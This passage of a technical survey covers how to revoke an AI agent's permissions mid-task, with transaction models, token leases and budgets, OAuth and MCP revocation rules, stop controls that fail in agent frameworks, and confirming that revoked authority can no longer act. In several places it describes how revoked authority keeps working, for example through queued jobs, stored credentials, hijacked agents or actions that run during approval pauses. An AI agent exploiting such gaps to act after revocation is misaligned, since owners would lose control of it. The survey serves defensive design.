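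Krishnan and colleagues consider the weak property reasonable for many reads, since the removed member could have read the old files anyway. They consider it risky for writes, because other people may use a bad change before anyone can reverse it. Most of an agent's effects are writes, so an agent needs the strong property. Even then, a revocation can occur between the refresh and the action unless the check is inside the write itself.

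### Transactions built for agents

In 2026, several research groups adapted transactions to agents. Only some of their systems account for the rules changing during a transaction.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) groups an agent's steps into a "semantic transaction". File changes go into a private copy of the workspace, and messages and other outside effects wait in an outbox. Before releasing anything, Cordon examines all the steps together, including where each piece of data came from. It compares them with the user's intent, the agent's authority and the system's policy as they stand at that time. Cordon therefore covers the rule set at least when it validates a transaction, so revoking a grant while an email waits in the outbox should stop the email.

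In the model, a change in delegated authority starts a new transaction. This keeps the old and new authority separate, but it can split a unit of work in two. In the database move, opening the firewall would belong to the first transaction and closing it to the second. Chen and colleagues do not specify whether the first transaction should then commit or abort. There is also a gap after validation. If the system crashes before it finishes a commit, it completes the commit on recovery as long as the files still match its records, but it does not check the rules at that point.

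Cordon stopped the harmful effect in all 45 risky workflows that its designers built, while methods based on existing defenses did so in 14. The workflows involved leaked secrets, changes to sensitive files and mass deletions. None changed the agent's authority partway through, so the rule about new transactions remains untested.

Sun, Wang and Li (2026), in *Agentic Transaction*, adapt the four classical database guarantees (atomicity, consistency, isolation and durability) to AI agents. Under their version of isolation, agents working at the same time must not interfere with each other in ways that make the results invalid. This covers prompts, memory, unfinished documents and tool budgets as well as ordinary data. Permissions are used to enforce isolation, for example by letting each sub-agent use only its own files. But Sun and colleagues don't treat the permissions themselves as shared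 data that an owner might change during the transaction, so their isolation guarantee doesn't cover them.

Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, classifies what can go wrong when several agents share memory and tools, and uses computer-checked proofs to show which safeguards prevent which anomalies. Four of the anomalies form a ladder of guarantees, in which each level excludes one more than the level below:

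| Level | Anomaly it adds to those excluded | What happens in the anomaly |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Stale generation | An agent reads a value, another agent changes it while the first is still generating, and the first acts on the old value |
| L2 | Causal cascade | An agent's work stands although it relied on work that the system has since aborted |
| L3 | Tool-effect reordering | Effects happen in a different order from the one the agent intended |
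| L4 | Phantom tool | An agent chooses a tool, and the tool is gone by the time the agent calls it |

The phantom tool is the anomaly closest to a permission change, since removing a tool is a crude form of revocation. Khan's safeguard prevented it in all 1,000 test runs, while it occurred in every run without the safeguard, but the safeguard has not yet been run with live language models. Khan describes the requirement as keeping the list of tools stable throughout an operation. If a system does this by delaying the removal, the agent keeps a tool that the owner is trying to take away. For an urgent revocation, the system should cancel the call instead.

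The list of tools doesn't include finer rules, such as a spending limit or a permitted recipient. A designer could cover these by storing them in the shared memory and making every operation read them. Acting on an outdated rule would then be a case of stale generation, which Khan prevented in systems that did run with live models. One of the three safeguards skips its check when an operation writes nothing to the shared memory. An agent that reads a rule and sends an email might write nothing there, so it would need one of the stricter safeguards. Of these, checking for conflicts at commit added about 8% to the number of tokens on one workload, while locking multiplied the cost by up to 1.6 with GPT-4o and 2.3 with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

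### Urgent revocations and long transactions

The main objection to treating an agent's task as a transaction is that the task may last for hours. If the agent locks the rules when it starts, an administrator who discovers that it is leaking data must wait for the task to finish before revoking any permissions. Snapshots avoid the wait, but the agent works from old rules for the whole task. A system could instead abort the task whenever the rules change, but this might discard hours of work and would not undo effects the task has already had outside the system. Berenson and colleagues warned that long transactions that change data fare badly under both locking and snapshot isolation.

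The usual reply is to keep transactions short by having the model reason and plan outside them. When the model is ready to act, the enforcement point reads the current rules, checks the action and commits the effect in a single transaction. A revocation then waits for at most one write. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, a checked write took about 50 milliseconds end to end.

Short transactions put each effect before or after the change, but they no longer protect the unit of work as a whole. In the earlier example, the agent exports customer records under the old rules and mails them out under the new ones, and each step passes in its own correct transaction.

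The continuous approach of Iskander and colleagues suggests that the enforcement point could catch this by also checking the unit's earlier steps against the current rules before each effect. It would block the mail because the new rules forbid the export. In the database move, though, the same check would stop the agent at step 5, because the agent may no longer open a firewall rule, as it did in step 2. The firewall would stay open and the application could not write, just as if the agent had stopped at once.

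## How long revoked permissions keep working

An enforcement point can check the current rules as part of each write only if it can read them. Many services read a token instead. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) describes a token as a cached copy of a permission. When the owner revokes the permission, the issuer's record changes, but every copy stays the same until something updates it or it expires. Processors have a similar problem when several cores keep copies of the same memory, and Parakhin borrows chip designers' solutions.

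Park and Sandhu (2004), in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model*, gave the first general model in which a system checks permission throughout use. In classic access control, the system checks a request once and then lets the access continue without further checks. In their model, the system can also check during use, and the use itself can change the facts being checked, for example when buying an e-book reduces the buyer's balance. Park and Sandhu described what a system should check but left the mechanism to others. When the permission and the resource are on different machines, real systems can only approximate continuous checking.

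### Four methods and their bounds

Parakhin compares four ways to make a revoked token stop working and gives the maximum number of unauthorized calls each allows after revocation. In the table, *v* is the number of calls the agent makes per tick (a unit of simulated time), and *d* is the network delay in ticks. The last column is for an agent making 100 calls per tick.

| Method | How the token stops working | Most unauthorized calls | At 100 calls per tick |
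|---|---|---|---|
| Push | The issuer notifies every holder | *v* × *d* | 100 × 5 = 500 |
| Lazy check | The holder asks the issuer every *c* ticks whether the token is still valid | *v* × (*d* + *c*) | 100 × (1 + 23) = 2,400 |
| Lease | The token expires after *L* ticks | *v* × *L* | 100 × 60 = 6,000 |
| Operation budget | The token expires after *n* calls | *n* | 50 |

Pushing a revocation to every token holder is fast when all of them are reachable. In the strict form, the issuer waits for each holder to confirm, so one offline agent can delay the whole revocation. If the issuer goes ahead anyway, that agent keeps a working token.

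Parakhin calls the second method "check-on-use", but the simulated agent checks only once every 23 ticks. Checking on every call would reduce *c* to zero and leave only the network delay. A delay of 1 tick still allows 100 calls after revocation. Each call would also require a message to the issuer.

The figures come from simulation. In this scenario the agent makes exactly 100 calls per tick, so all ten runs gave identical results. The runs confirm the arithmetic but provide no evidence about real systems. The comparison also slightly favors the lazy check, because its delay is 1 tick and the push's is 5. With a 5-tick delay, the lazy check's bound would be 2,800.

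The ranking changes in Parakhin's other scenarios. In one, a monitor detects that an agent has started making 12 calls per tick and automatically revokes its permissions. The lazy check allowed about 11 unauthorized calls on average, an operation budget of 100 allowed 16, and pushing allowed 108 because the agent kept working during the 10 ticks the message took to arrive. A 3,000-tick lease allowed 2,951 and would have allowed more if the simulation had run longer.

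All four bounds count only new calls. A copying job that the database server accepted before the revocation keeps running under any of them.

### Leases

The lease comes from research on file servers. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) defines it as a contract that gives its holder specified rights over property for a limited period. A computer with a lease on a file can use its own copy without contacting the server. The server may not change the file until each leaseholder has approved the change or its lease has expired. These leases also covered the information about who may open the file, so the method applied to permissions from the start.

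Gray and Cheriton's leases prevent anyone from using an outdated copy by delaying a change to wait for the leaseholders. With an access token, the issuer records the revocation at once, but the holder can keep using the old permission until the token expires. The maximum delay before a change takes effect everywhere is the same in both cases, but with leases the owner is told that the change has happened only once it has taken effect everywhere. A token issuer could do the same by reporting a revocation as pending until the last token has expired. It would also have to refuse renewals in the meantime, as Gray and Cheriton's server grants no new leases on a file while a change is pending.

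The best length for a lease depends on how often the holder uses it. If a holder makes *R* requests per second and the lease lasts *t* seconds, one renewal covers about 1 + *Rt* requests. Gray and Cheriton measured 0.864 reads per second on their system, so a 10-second lease needed about a tenth as many messages as checking on every read, and longer leases saved few more.

An agent that reasons before each step typically makes one call every 10 seconds. At that rate, a 10-second lease saves only about half the messages. The agent may as well check its permissions on every call, since a short message adds negligible time to several seconds of reasoning. Leases and budgets are more useful when an agent starts a script that makes hundreds of calls without going back to the model.

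With short leases, an agent can also lose a permission that nobody has withdrawn, if the issuer is unreachable when the lease runs out. In the database move, this could happen while the agent is copying the orders, which would leave the firewall open, as a badly timed revocation would.

### What an operation budget limits

Budgets are an old idea too. Park and Sandhu mention a 1997 model of task-based authorization in which a permission is good for one use or a fixed number of uses. Parakhin's contribution is to treat the budget as a limit on the damage after a revocation. In the proof, the agent has to renew its token after *n* calls, and the owner revokes the permission when the agent has made *k* of them. The agent can then make at most *n* − *k* more calls, because the issuer refuses the renewal. The number of unauthorized calls therefore can't exceed *n*, however fast the agent works.

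But the bound doesn't limit time. An agent that makes one call every 10 seconds takes more than eight minutes to use up a budget of 50, whereas a 60-second lease would stop it after about six calls. The lease allows fewer calls whenever *v* × *L* is less than *n*, which here means fewer than 50 calls a minute. In Parakhin's payments scenario, where agents act more slowly, a budget of 60 allowed 32 unauthorized calls on average, slightly more than the 30 allowed by a lease that had 20 ticks left to run. A token can combine both limits by expiring after 50 calls or 60 seconds, whichever comes first.

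The budget also counts every call equally, though some calls do far more harm than others. Parakhin acknowledges that an attacker who controls the agent could use the remaining calls for the most damaging operations. In the database move, a budget of one call is enough to delete the old copy. The service should check the current rules on every call that could do this kind of damage, and use budgets only for reads and other low-risk operations.

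Each permission also has its own budget. An agent with ten permissions and a budget of 50 calls for each could make 500 unauthorized calls if the owner revoked them all, and any helper agents with their own tokens would add to the total. Splitting a broad permission into narrow ones makes it easier to find a safe moment for a change, but it also raises the maximum number of unauthorized calls unless the owner divides the budget too.

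Parakhin calculates the overhead of renewals as the renewal time divided by *n*, the number of calls in the budget. With a renewal time of one tick, this comes to 2% for a budget of 50 and 10% for a budget of 10. These percentages are the share of calls that need a renewal, and the share of time spent waiting for renewals can be much larger. An agent making 100 calls per tick uses up a budget of 50 in half a tick. If it then has to wait a whole tick for the renewal, it spends two-thirds of its time waiting.

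In the simulation, the agent keeps the count, which offers no protection if an attacker controls the agent or copies its token into another program. An enforcement point can keep the count instead, but if several services accept the same token, they have to share one count, which requires some of the communication that tokens were supposed to avoid.

### Lending an approval to another service

When one service holds the approval and another holds the resource, Santos-Grueiro's CommitGate relies on a reservation, which is a temporary grant for a single write. It works as follows:

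1. The approval service checks that the justification for the effect is valid.
2. It issues a reservation that names the grant, the version of the policy, the exact effect, the version of the resource, an expiry time and an identifier that nobody has used before.
3. The resource service checks that the request matches the reservation, that the resource is still at the named version, and that the reservation is unexpired and unused.
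4. It makes the change and marks the identifier as used, in one indivisible operation.

The reservation amounts to a lease with a budget of one call, tied to a single effect. This removes the main weakness of ordinary budgets, since an attacker can't choose what to do with the remaining call.

If a reservation's lifetime is τ and the two services' clocks are each within ε of the true time, the resource service may accept the reservation up to τ + 2ε after the approval service issued it. The 2ε is the worst case, in which the approval service's clock runs fast by ε, so the expiry time it writes is too late, and the resource service's clock runs slow by ε, so it reaches that time late. If the owner revokes the approval just after step 2, the write can still go ahead for almost the whole of that period. Gray and Cheriton instead allow for clock error by having the holder give up its lease slightly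 early. A resource service could likewise stop accepting reservations 2ε before they expire, but it would then refuse a few valid ones.

In practice, clock error matters much less than the reservation's lifetime. The clocks on the two cloud machines in Santos-Grueiro's tests differed by less than a millisecond. When each of sixteen workers had its own process and wrote to a separate target, at least 95% of writes finished within 100 milliseconds, and more than 99% within 300. When all sixteen shared one process on a desktop computer, the median delay between issuing a reservation and using it was 342 milliseconds, and almost no writes finished within 100. The lifetime therefore has to be long enough for a slow caller. The program should request the reservation only after the model has settled on the action. Otherwise the reservation would have to last through several seconds of reasoning.

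The approval service also checks only once whether earlier steps have finished and whether the agent's run is still active, so canceling the run later doesn't cancel the reservation. Santos-Grueiro notes that immediate revocation would require either reservations that the approval service can cancel or a commit that both services carry out together. The tests of revocation during a reservation's lifetime used only simulated time.

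### What the standards require

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines the standard way to cancel an OAuth token. OAuth uses access tokens to reach a service and refresh tokens, which usually last longer, to obtain new access tokens. A server that follows the standard must be able to revoke refresh tokens, but the ability to revoke access tokens is only recommended. The standard describes invalidation as immediate, but notes that it may take effect later on some servers than on others. Implementers are expected to minimize this delay, but the standard sets no limit on it.

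How quickly a revocation takes effect depends on the token's design. If the token only refers to a record at the issuer, the service must look up that record each time, so a revocation takes effect on the next call. A service can check a self-contained token without contacting the issuer, so revoking it immediately requires an additional connection between the two, which the standard doesn't define. The alternative is to issue short-lived tokens, which are leases.

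An owner can also revoke the wrong token. If the owner revokes only the access token, the server may revoke the refresh token too but doesn't have to, and an agent that still has a working refresh token can get another access token. If the owner revokes only the refresh token, existing access tokens may work until they expire. Lodderstedt and colleagues mainly had in mind programs that hand back their own tokens when a user logs out or uninstalls them. The revocation request has to come from the program that holds the token, so an owner who wants to cut off an uncooperative agent needs a separate control at the issuer.

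*OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025), a final specification approved by the OpenID Foundation, defines messages for the push method. One message reports that a session has been revoked. Another reports that a token's contents have changed, so an issuer can announce a narrower role without ending the session. Receivers can then restrict access, but the definitions of these messages set no deadline for doing so. Each message can record both when the change happened and when the issuer wrote the message. In one of the profile's examples, these times are 168 seconds apart. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show that a push need not be prompt.

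Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common interface between AI programs and outside services. The protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the current version of its rules, makes authorization optional, but services that use it over the web must validate the token on every request. Validating a self-contained token may establish only that it is genuine and unexpired, so a revoked token could still pass. The protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived access tokens without giving a length. Neither document sets out a procedure for revocation, and the protocol does not build on the OAuth revocation standard.

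Arcade, a software vendor that employs a contributor to the protocol, suggests that an access token might last 15 minutes or longer. In 15 minutes, an agent that makes a call every 10 seconds makes 90 calls, and a script that makes 100 calls per second makes 90,000.

The current version also changed how an agent asks for more permissions during a task, partly to support long-running work, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. When a service refuses a request because the token lacks a permission, the agent's program should ask for a new token that covers the missing permission and everything it requested before. This keeps the agent from losing permissions it still needs, but it can also restore permissions that were withdrawn. In the database move, suppose the owner has withdrawn the network permission and the agent later needs permission to delete the old copy. Its program would ask for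 both. Unless the issuer keeps a record of the withdrawal and applies it, a user who means to approve only the deletion could give the network permission back.

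## Confirming that revoked authority can no longer act

Suppose that during the database move, the agent schedules a job on the database server to delete the old copy at midnight. That afternoon, the owner cancels the task, sees the agent's process end, and revokes its token. All three steps succeed, but the server still deletes the old copy at midnight because the job no longer depends on the agent, the process or the token.

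The owner needs to know when the system has reached authorization quiescence, the state in which a revoked grant can no longer lead to any new effect by any route. Unlike the quiescence of a software component, it doesn't require anything to be idle, since the same agents may keep working under other grants. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain why the usual signs of a successful stop aren't enough to establish that a system has reached this state.

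| Sign | What it establishes | What may still act |
|---|---|---|
| A service confirms cancellation | The service accepted or attempted the cancellation | The underlying work, helper tasks, messages already passed on |
| The process ends | That process has stopped | Remote tasks, queued messages, scheduled jobs, credentials held elsewhere |
| The issuer revokes the token | The issuer no longer treats that token as valid | Credentials derived from it, cached approvals, work a service has already accepted |
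| A service reports nothing pending | Its own queue is empty | Messages on their way to or from another service |

Adding the signs together doesn't help much, because the same queued message can escape all of them.

The protocols that agents use to hand over tasks don't guarantee that a cancelled task has stopped. According to Zhu and Wang, the Model Context Protocol's draft extension for long tasks treats cancellation as a change of status that may take time to spread. A2A, a protocol for passing tasks between agents, specifies only an attempt to cancel. Zhu and Wang consider this reasonable, since remote work may already be impossible to stop. A confirmation of cancellation is therefore evidence only that the service received the request.

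Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Does Authorization End?*, reproduced the problem in widely used server software. In all 10 trials of Kafka, which passes records between programs, a request approved earlier still wrote its record after every server in the test had applied the revocation of the write permission. In all 30 trials of NATS, a messaging system, work already handed out still led to a published result, even though the queue showed nothing stored or pending. Kubernetes, which manages programs across many machines, saved a change under a revoked permission in all 30 trials. The tests deliberately held work back, so they show that this can happen but don't measure how often it does.

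The Kafka result also corrected an error in Santos-Grueiro's analysis, which at first treated the revocation as complete once every server had applied it. That model described the servers' permissions correctly but did not extend to the commit point. The repaired version blocks new use of the permission and waits for earlier requests to finish before confirming the revocation. No late write occurred in 10 trials.

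### Four promises that agent frameworks break

Stopping can fail even within a single agent program. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested the controls of six open-source frameworks for building agents: LangGraph for Python, LangGraph for JavaScript, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. An operator would naturally expect each control to do what its name suggests.

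| Control | Implied promise | Frameworks that broke it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause for approval | No controlled effect happens until a person decides | 5 of 5 |
| Reject | A rejected action never happens | 5 of 5 |
| Resume | The agent does not repeat an effect it has already had | 2 of 5 |
| Cancel or time out | After the program reports the stop, nothing more happens | 6 of 6 |

No framework met all its guarantees. CrewAI is not counted in the first two rows because it asks for a person's opinion only after the action, and Khan reports no result for it on resuming. The pauses failed because they held only the part of the run that had asked for approval while parallel work continued, so an action could already have happened by the time a person rejected it. Only the two versions of LangGraph, which restart a step from its beginning, repeated effects. When cancelled, three of the Python frameworks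 stopped cleanly if the program could interrupt the tool, but not if the tool ran on a separate thread.

Khan accepts that no formal specification contains these promises, and derives them from the names of the controls, the documentation and practical guides. The vendors could object that they never made them, and LangGraph's documentation does disclose that a resumed step starts over. But someone who clicks "reject" on a refund surely expects the refund not to happen.

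These tests used no language model, because the faults are in the frameworks. To find out whether models trigger them, Khan ran four models on LangGraph, 300 times each, on three tasks. An action went ahead during the pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek. The models differed only because they planned their work differently. Whenever a plan made the failure possible, the framework let the action through. GPT-4o had similar failure rates on LlamaIndex Workflows (121 of 300) and the JavaScript version of LangGraph (143 of 300).

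Khan chose tasks that tend to expose the fault, so the overall rate of 18% does not represent everyday use. On the customer-service tasks of tau-bench, models mostly took consequential actions one at a time, and the pattern behind the 215 failures never appeared. A search of public issue trackers found thirteen direct reports of failed stop controls, but no reports of an action going ahead while the user was deciding on it. Newer models may plan differently, which would change how often the fault causes failures without fixing it.

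### A gate outside the framework

Khan's repair is SoundGate, a separate program that must release every effect before a tool may carry it out. Each effect has an identifier made up of its run and a key, and the key stays the same if the framework repeats the step. When a tool submits an effect, the gate works through these rules in order:

1. If someone has canceled the run, refuse.
2. If the gate has already released this effect, refuse it as a duplicate.
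3. If a person has rejected the effect, refuse.
4. If the effect needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

The framework can still run steps in the wrong order, but no effect happens without a release. With the gate in place, none of the 1,200 live runs had an effect during the pause, and each write took about a millisecond longer. The agent keeps reading and planning while an effect waits. A tool that can't reach the gate must treat this as a refusal.

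A framework could build the same check into its own code. Khan argues that any framework that runs actions in parallel must make them wait for the approval, let some of them through, or consult something outside the step's own schedule. An external gate provides the third option for every framework, without each vendor having to change its software.

The gate works only if every tool call goes through it, so a tool that a programmer forgot to connect would bypass it. Khan mostly prevents this with operating-system controls that block the tool's process from reaching anything on the network except the gate. A forgotten tool then fails with an error that somebody will notice. Messages between programs on the same machine and writes to shared files need additional controls of this kind.

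SoundGate can't recall an effect after releasing it to an outside service. It also keeps its records by run rather than by grant, which is what an owner revokes. If the agent has delegated work to a helper that belongs to another company or is shared by several owners, canceling the agent's run doesn't determine what the helper may still do.

### What "revoke" can mean under delegation

When an agent has passed some of its authority to a helper, revoking the agent's grant leaves open what the helper should lose. *Revocations* (Hagström, Jajodia and colleagues, 2001) reduced the possibilities to three choices with two options each, which gives eight kinds of revocation. *Modelling Delegation and Revocation Schemes in IDP* (Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues, 2014) describes them as follows, applied here to an owner who revokes an agent's grant.

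| Question | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to those the agent gave access? | Local: they keep it | Global: they lose it, unless they also have it from elsewhere |
| What happens to grants the agent has from other people? | Weak: they stay | Strong: the owner also removes those whose givers depend on the owner |
| How does the owner take the grant away? | Delete: the grant disappears | Negative: a prohibition suspends the grant until someone lifts it |

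In a local revocation, deleting only the grant to the agent would remove the authority that the helper's access depends on. The system therefore also replaces the agent's grant to the helper with an equivalent one directly from the owner.

Whether to revoke locally or globally depends on why the owner is revoking. Cramer and colleagues say that when an employee moves to another job, coworkers should keep the access the employee gave them, but when a user has abused their rights, any access they gave others is suspect. Similarly, an owner might revoke locally when an agent has finished its part of a project, and globally when it may have followed instructions planted by an attacker.

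The definitions themselves can produce odd results when delegation and revocation happen at nearly the same time. *Postulates for Revocation Schemes*, by Cramer and Casini, gives an example that applies easily to agents. An owner has given access separately to an agent and to a helper. The agent is about to grant the helper the same access again, and the owner is about to revoke the agent's access with a strong global deletion. If the owner revokes first, the helper is unaffected. If the agent grants first, the helper loses everything, including the access that came directly from the owner, even though nobody intended the order to matter. Agents that delegate automatically could run into this more often than people do, and a system should record which meaning of "revoke" the owner chose.

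### How to retire a grant everywhere

Once the owner has decided who should lose authority, somebody still has to establish that the old authority has stopped acting. Zhu and Wang's procedure does this for one original grant and everything that people or agents have delegated from it:

1. A ledger, which holds the official record of grants, marks the grant as retired. In the same indivisible write, it freezes a list of the services and message channels that work under the grant can reach, and a list of the messages then in transit under it. This is the cut. After it, nobody can use the grant to issue, pass on or enlarge any authority.
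2. The system finds everything that still relies on the grant, including tasks, credentials, queued messages, scheduled jobs and reservations.
3. Each enforcement point verifies the cut and installs a barrier. From then on it refuses every effect that relies on the retired grant.
4. Each service deals with its remaining items. It must close them, transfer them to another valid grant, or provide a receipt for each effect that it accepted before its barrier.
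5. The services account for every message in transit.
6. A verifier combines the services' signed reports and reaches a verdict.

The cut doesn't stop work that already has authority. Suppose the ledger makes the cut at noon and the database server installs its barrier three seconds later. If the server accepts a deletion one second after noon, the deletion stands, but the server must produce a receipt showing it accepted the deletion before the barrier. The server refuses a deletion that arrives five seconds after noon. It decides this from the order of entries in its own log, so its clock doesn't have to match the ledger's.

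The procedure does not limit the time between the cut and the last barrier. If the database server is unreachable for an hour, the old grant may keep working there for an hour. The owner can learn from the verdict when this period has ended, but the verdict does not shorten it.

Messages in transit need their own step because every service can truthfully report that it has nothing pending while a message is still traveling between two of them. Let *T* be the list of messages frozen at the cut, *S* the messages that the services report having sent, and *R* the messages with a recorded final outcome. The accounts balance only if

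> *S* = *T* = *R*

Each message has its own identifier and exactly one final outcome: a listed service accepted it, a barrier refused it, or it expired. A service that accepted a message must also account for the work the message started. Comparing totals would not be enough, because one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out.

### Three verdicts

| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| Not quiescent | The evidence reveals something that can still act, an effect accepted after a barrier, or a message or effect that nobody has accounted for |
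| Indeterminate | No such problem is known, but some evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory |
| Quiescent | Every listed service has reported, every barrier is in place, and every item, effect and message has an acceptable outcome |

If there is both a known problem and missing evidence, the known problem determines the verdict. A timeout, any number of retries or an assurance from the agent cannot change either of the other verdicts to "quiescent".

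Zhu and Wang prove that this strictness is unavoidable. A service that can neither list its pending work nor install a barrier might have nothing pending, or it might hold a delayed job that can still act under the old grant. The evidence from everywhere else is identical in both cases, so a verifier that answers "quiescent" is wrong in the second. A verifier that never gives this answer is safe, but it can't confirm quiescence in the first.

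Even a "quiescent" verdict means only that a permission can no longer cause new effects. In the database move, the owner could get this verdict for the network permission while the firewall was still open. The verdict would also mean that the agent could no longer use that permission to close the firewall.

### A worker with two owners

Zhu and Wang's main example is a remote worker that serves two owners, A and B, under separate grants. Under A's grant, earlier work has queued a message and made a reservation with a provider. A now wants to stop. The service confirms the cancellation, the issuer revokes the first token, and A's local process exits. But the worker can still pick up the message and turn the reservation into, say, a purchase.

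A could have the system delete the worker, but that would also end the work it does for B. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, measured this kind of damage. They treat delegations as arrows in a network that starts from trusted owners. Write reach(*G*) for all the agents that someone can get to by following arrows in the network *G*. If an owner withdraws one delegation *e*, the agents that should lose their authority are

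> reach(*G*) − reach(*G* without *e*)

These are the agents whose chains of authority all ran through *e*. In 320 test withdrawals, the affected agent had another valid delegation. The formula kept all 320 agents working, while the common method of revoking an agent together with everything below it cut off all 320. The workflows ran on real LangGraph software, but Liu and colleagues designed them for the test, so the count is weak evidence of how often agents have two sources of authority.

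Revocation can also remove too little authority. When Liu and colleagues limited revocation to the organization that started it, it fell short in all 880 cases where it should have reached another organization. Handling simultaneous withdrawals one at a time causes a similar error. If A and B both withdraw their grants to a worker, and the system checks each withdrawal against the original network, it finds the other grant still in place each time and leaves the worker authorized. In randomly generated networks, this shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21% of the batches tested.

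Liu and colleagues' formula lets the shared worker keep its authority when only A withdraws. But leaving the worker alone is also wrong, because the formula covers only the worker, not the queued purchase that A's grant authorized. If the system checks only whether the worker is still authorized, the worker will complete that purchase after A has withdrawn, using A's authority under B's name. Zhu and Wang call this laundering.

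Their solution is to record, for each piece of work, every smallest set of grants that would be enough to authorize it, and which set the system actually used. If the sets are {A} and {B}, either grant is enough by itself. If the only set is {A, B}, the work needs both. When A's grant ends, work authorized under {A} can continue only through an explicit transfer to {B}, which does the following in one indivisible operation:

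1. It checks that B's grant is currently valid and is enough by itself for this work.
2. It makes the authorization decision again, without A's grant.
3. It replaces {A} with {B} in the record, leaving the operation and its permitted effects exactly as they were.
4. It issues a receipt that can't serve for any other transfer.

Work that B's grant authorized from the start continues. The queued purchase may go ahead if B's grant covers it and the transfer succeeds. Otherwise, the provider's barrier blocks it. Work that needed both grants must stop because no remaining set of grants authorizes it. Anything the worker has delegated must be included in the same transfer or have its own.

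However, the transfer is safe only if the worker can be trusted. If A withdrew because the worker seemed to be following an attacker's instructions, B's grant is still valid and the check passes. Even a strong revocation, as Hagström and colleagues define it, would not remove B's grant, because B's authority doesn't depend on A. A would have to warn B, and the system should hold back transfers until B has answered.

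### Seventeen cases and 44 altered records

Zhu and Wang tested the procedure on a single computer, with a program that keeps the ledger and one protected enforcement point. In all the central cases, a worker has already scheduled an effect when the owner steps in.

| What the owner did | Cases | The late effect |
|---|---|---|
| Canceled the task | 2 | Accepted |
| Made the cut, with no barrier | 1 | Accepted |
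| Made the cut and installed the barrier | 2 | Refused |
| The same, then restarted the ledger | 1 | Refused |
| The same, with a second process still holding the old state | 1 | Refused |

The comparison shows that the barrier, not the worker's confirmation, stops the effect, since the worker presented the effect after confirming the cancellation. In the other ten cases, the program returned "indeterminate" when a barrier or a service's evidence was missing, and "not quiescent" when work was unfinished or a message was in transit. It transferred the shared worker's task to B's current grant, and it refused an effect that needed both grants but came with only B's. All 17 cases ended as expected.

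A separate checker, which shares no code with the ledger, gave the same result for all 17. Zhu and Wang then altered the records in 44 ways, for example by making a message appear to have been sent after the cut. Each time, they recalculated the digital fingerprints that would otherwise have revealed the tampering. The checker rejected all 44, so it must examine what the records mean as well as whether they are intact.

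The tests used no real provider. The effects were harmless entries in a file, and names such as MCP and A2A stood for types of service, not for working connections. The tests therefore support the claim that the program follows its design, but not that a payment company or a cloud provider could supply the barriers and receipts the design needs. Zhu and Wang also wrote the ledger, the checker and the list of expected results, so if they misunderstood the problem, the mistake could have affected all three.

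### The assumptions most likely to fail

Zhu and Wang prove that a verdict of "quiescent" is always correct under nine assumptions. Several are ordinary, such as unforgeable signatures and records that survive a crash. For agents, the assumptions least likely to hold are that the inventory of services is complete and that the services cooperate.

An incomplete inventory is more dangerous than a listed service that doesn't report. A missing report makes the verdict "indeterminate", but the verifier can't detect a service missing from the inventory and may wrongly return "quiescent". An agent with a command shell can create a scheduled job or store a credential in an unlisted location. Santos-Grueiro's analysis also can't detect a route that is absent from both the evidence and the model. An owner can make the inventory more reliable by restricting the agent's network access to the listed services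 from the start, with controls like those Khan used to protect the gate.

An owner can't confirm that revoked authority can no longer be used unless the services involved cooperate. Each service has to list its pending work, identify which items rely on a particular grant, block that grant, and account for each message. Cancellation in agent protocols and OAuth token revocation provide only parts of this. An owner can put a gate in front of an uncooperative service to block new requests, but the gate can't show what the service accepted earlier.

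Expiry is a partial substitute. Zhu and Wang accept it as evidence if the service enforces it, the clock is trustworthy, and it also covers any work derived from the expired item. A reservation that lapses after ten minutes becomes harmless on its own if nobody has used it by then. The midnight deletion doesn't expire, so the database server has to be able to find and cancel the job.

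## Finishing, undoing or repairing a half-done task

Suppose the owner of the database has confirmed that the withdrawn network permission can no longer cause any new effect. The firewall is still open and the old database still accepts no writes, so somebody has to deal with both. The agent could finish the job under an exception to the new rules, undo what it has done so far, or make a new plan that the new rules allow.

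Some half-done tasks don't need to be finished, undone or repaired. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends that a system return partial results from the sources it may still use, instead of failing entirely. This works for an agent that loses access to two of the ten reports it is summarizing, but not for the database move, because a database with customers and no orders is useless.

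### Finishing under an exception

After step 4, the owner could let steps 5 to 7 run under the old rules and apply the new ones from step 8. This preserves version consistency and gives the same result as stamping requests with a version. It is usually the best option when few steps remain and the change is unrelated to the agent's conduct, for example when a company adopts a new policy for all its agents.

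If the owner suspects that the agent is following an attacker's instructions, letting it finish is the worst option, because it keeps control of an open firewall. Even if the agent is trustworthy, the exception that lets it finish needs a narrow scope and a time limit, as does a permission that stays in force while a change waits for a safe moment. An exception that just restores "may change network settings" cancels the owner's change.

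### Undoing with sagas

The standard method for undoing a long task comes from Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*. They wanted to avoid the delays that long database transactions cause. A saga is a long transaction that a programmer has split into short ones, *T*₁ to *T*ₙ, so that other people's transactions can run in between. Each step except the last has a compensation, *C*₁ to *C*ₙ₋₁. The database guarantees that it will run one of two sequences:

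> *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ
>
> *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₂, *C*₁ (for some *j* less than *n*)

A compensation doesn't necessarily restore the earlier data. If a step reserved a seat on a flight, its compensation subtracts one from the number of reservations. It can't put back the old number, because other passengers may have booked or canceled since.

In the database move, a change after step 4 would trigger the compensations for steps 4, 3 and 2. The agent would delete the copied customers, make the old database writable again and close the firewall rule.

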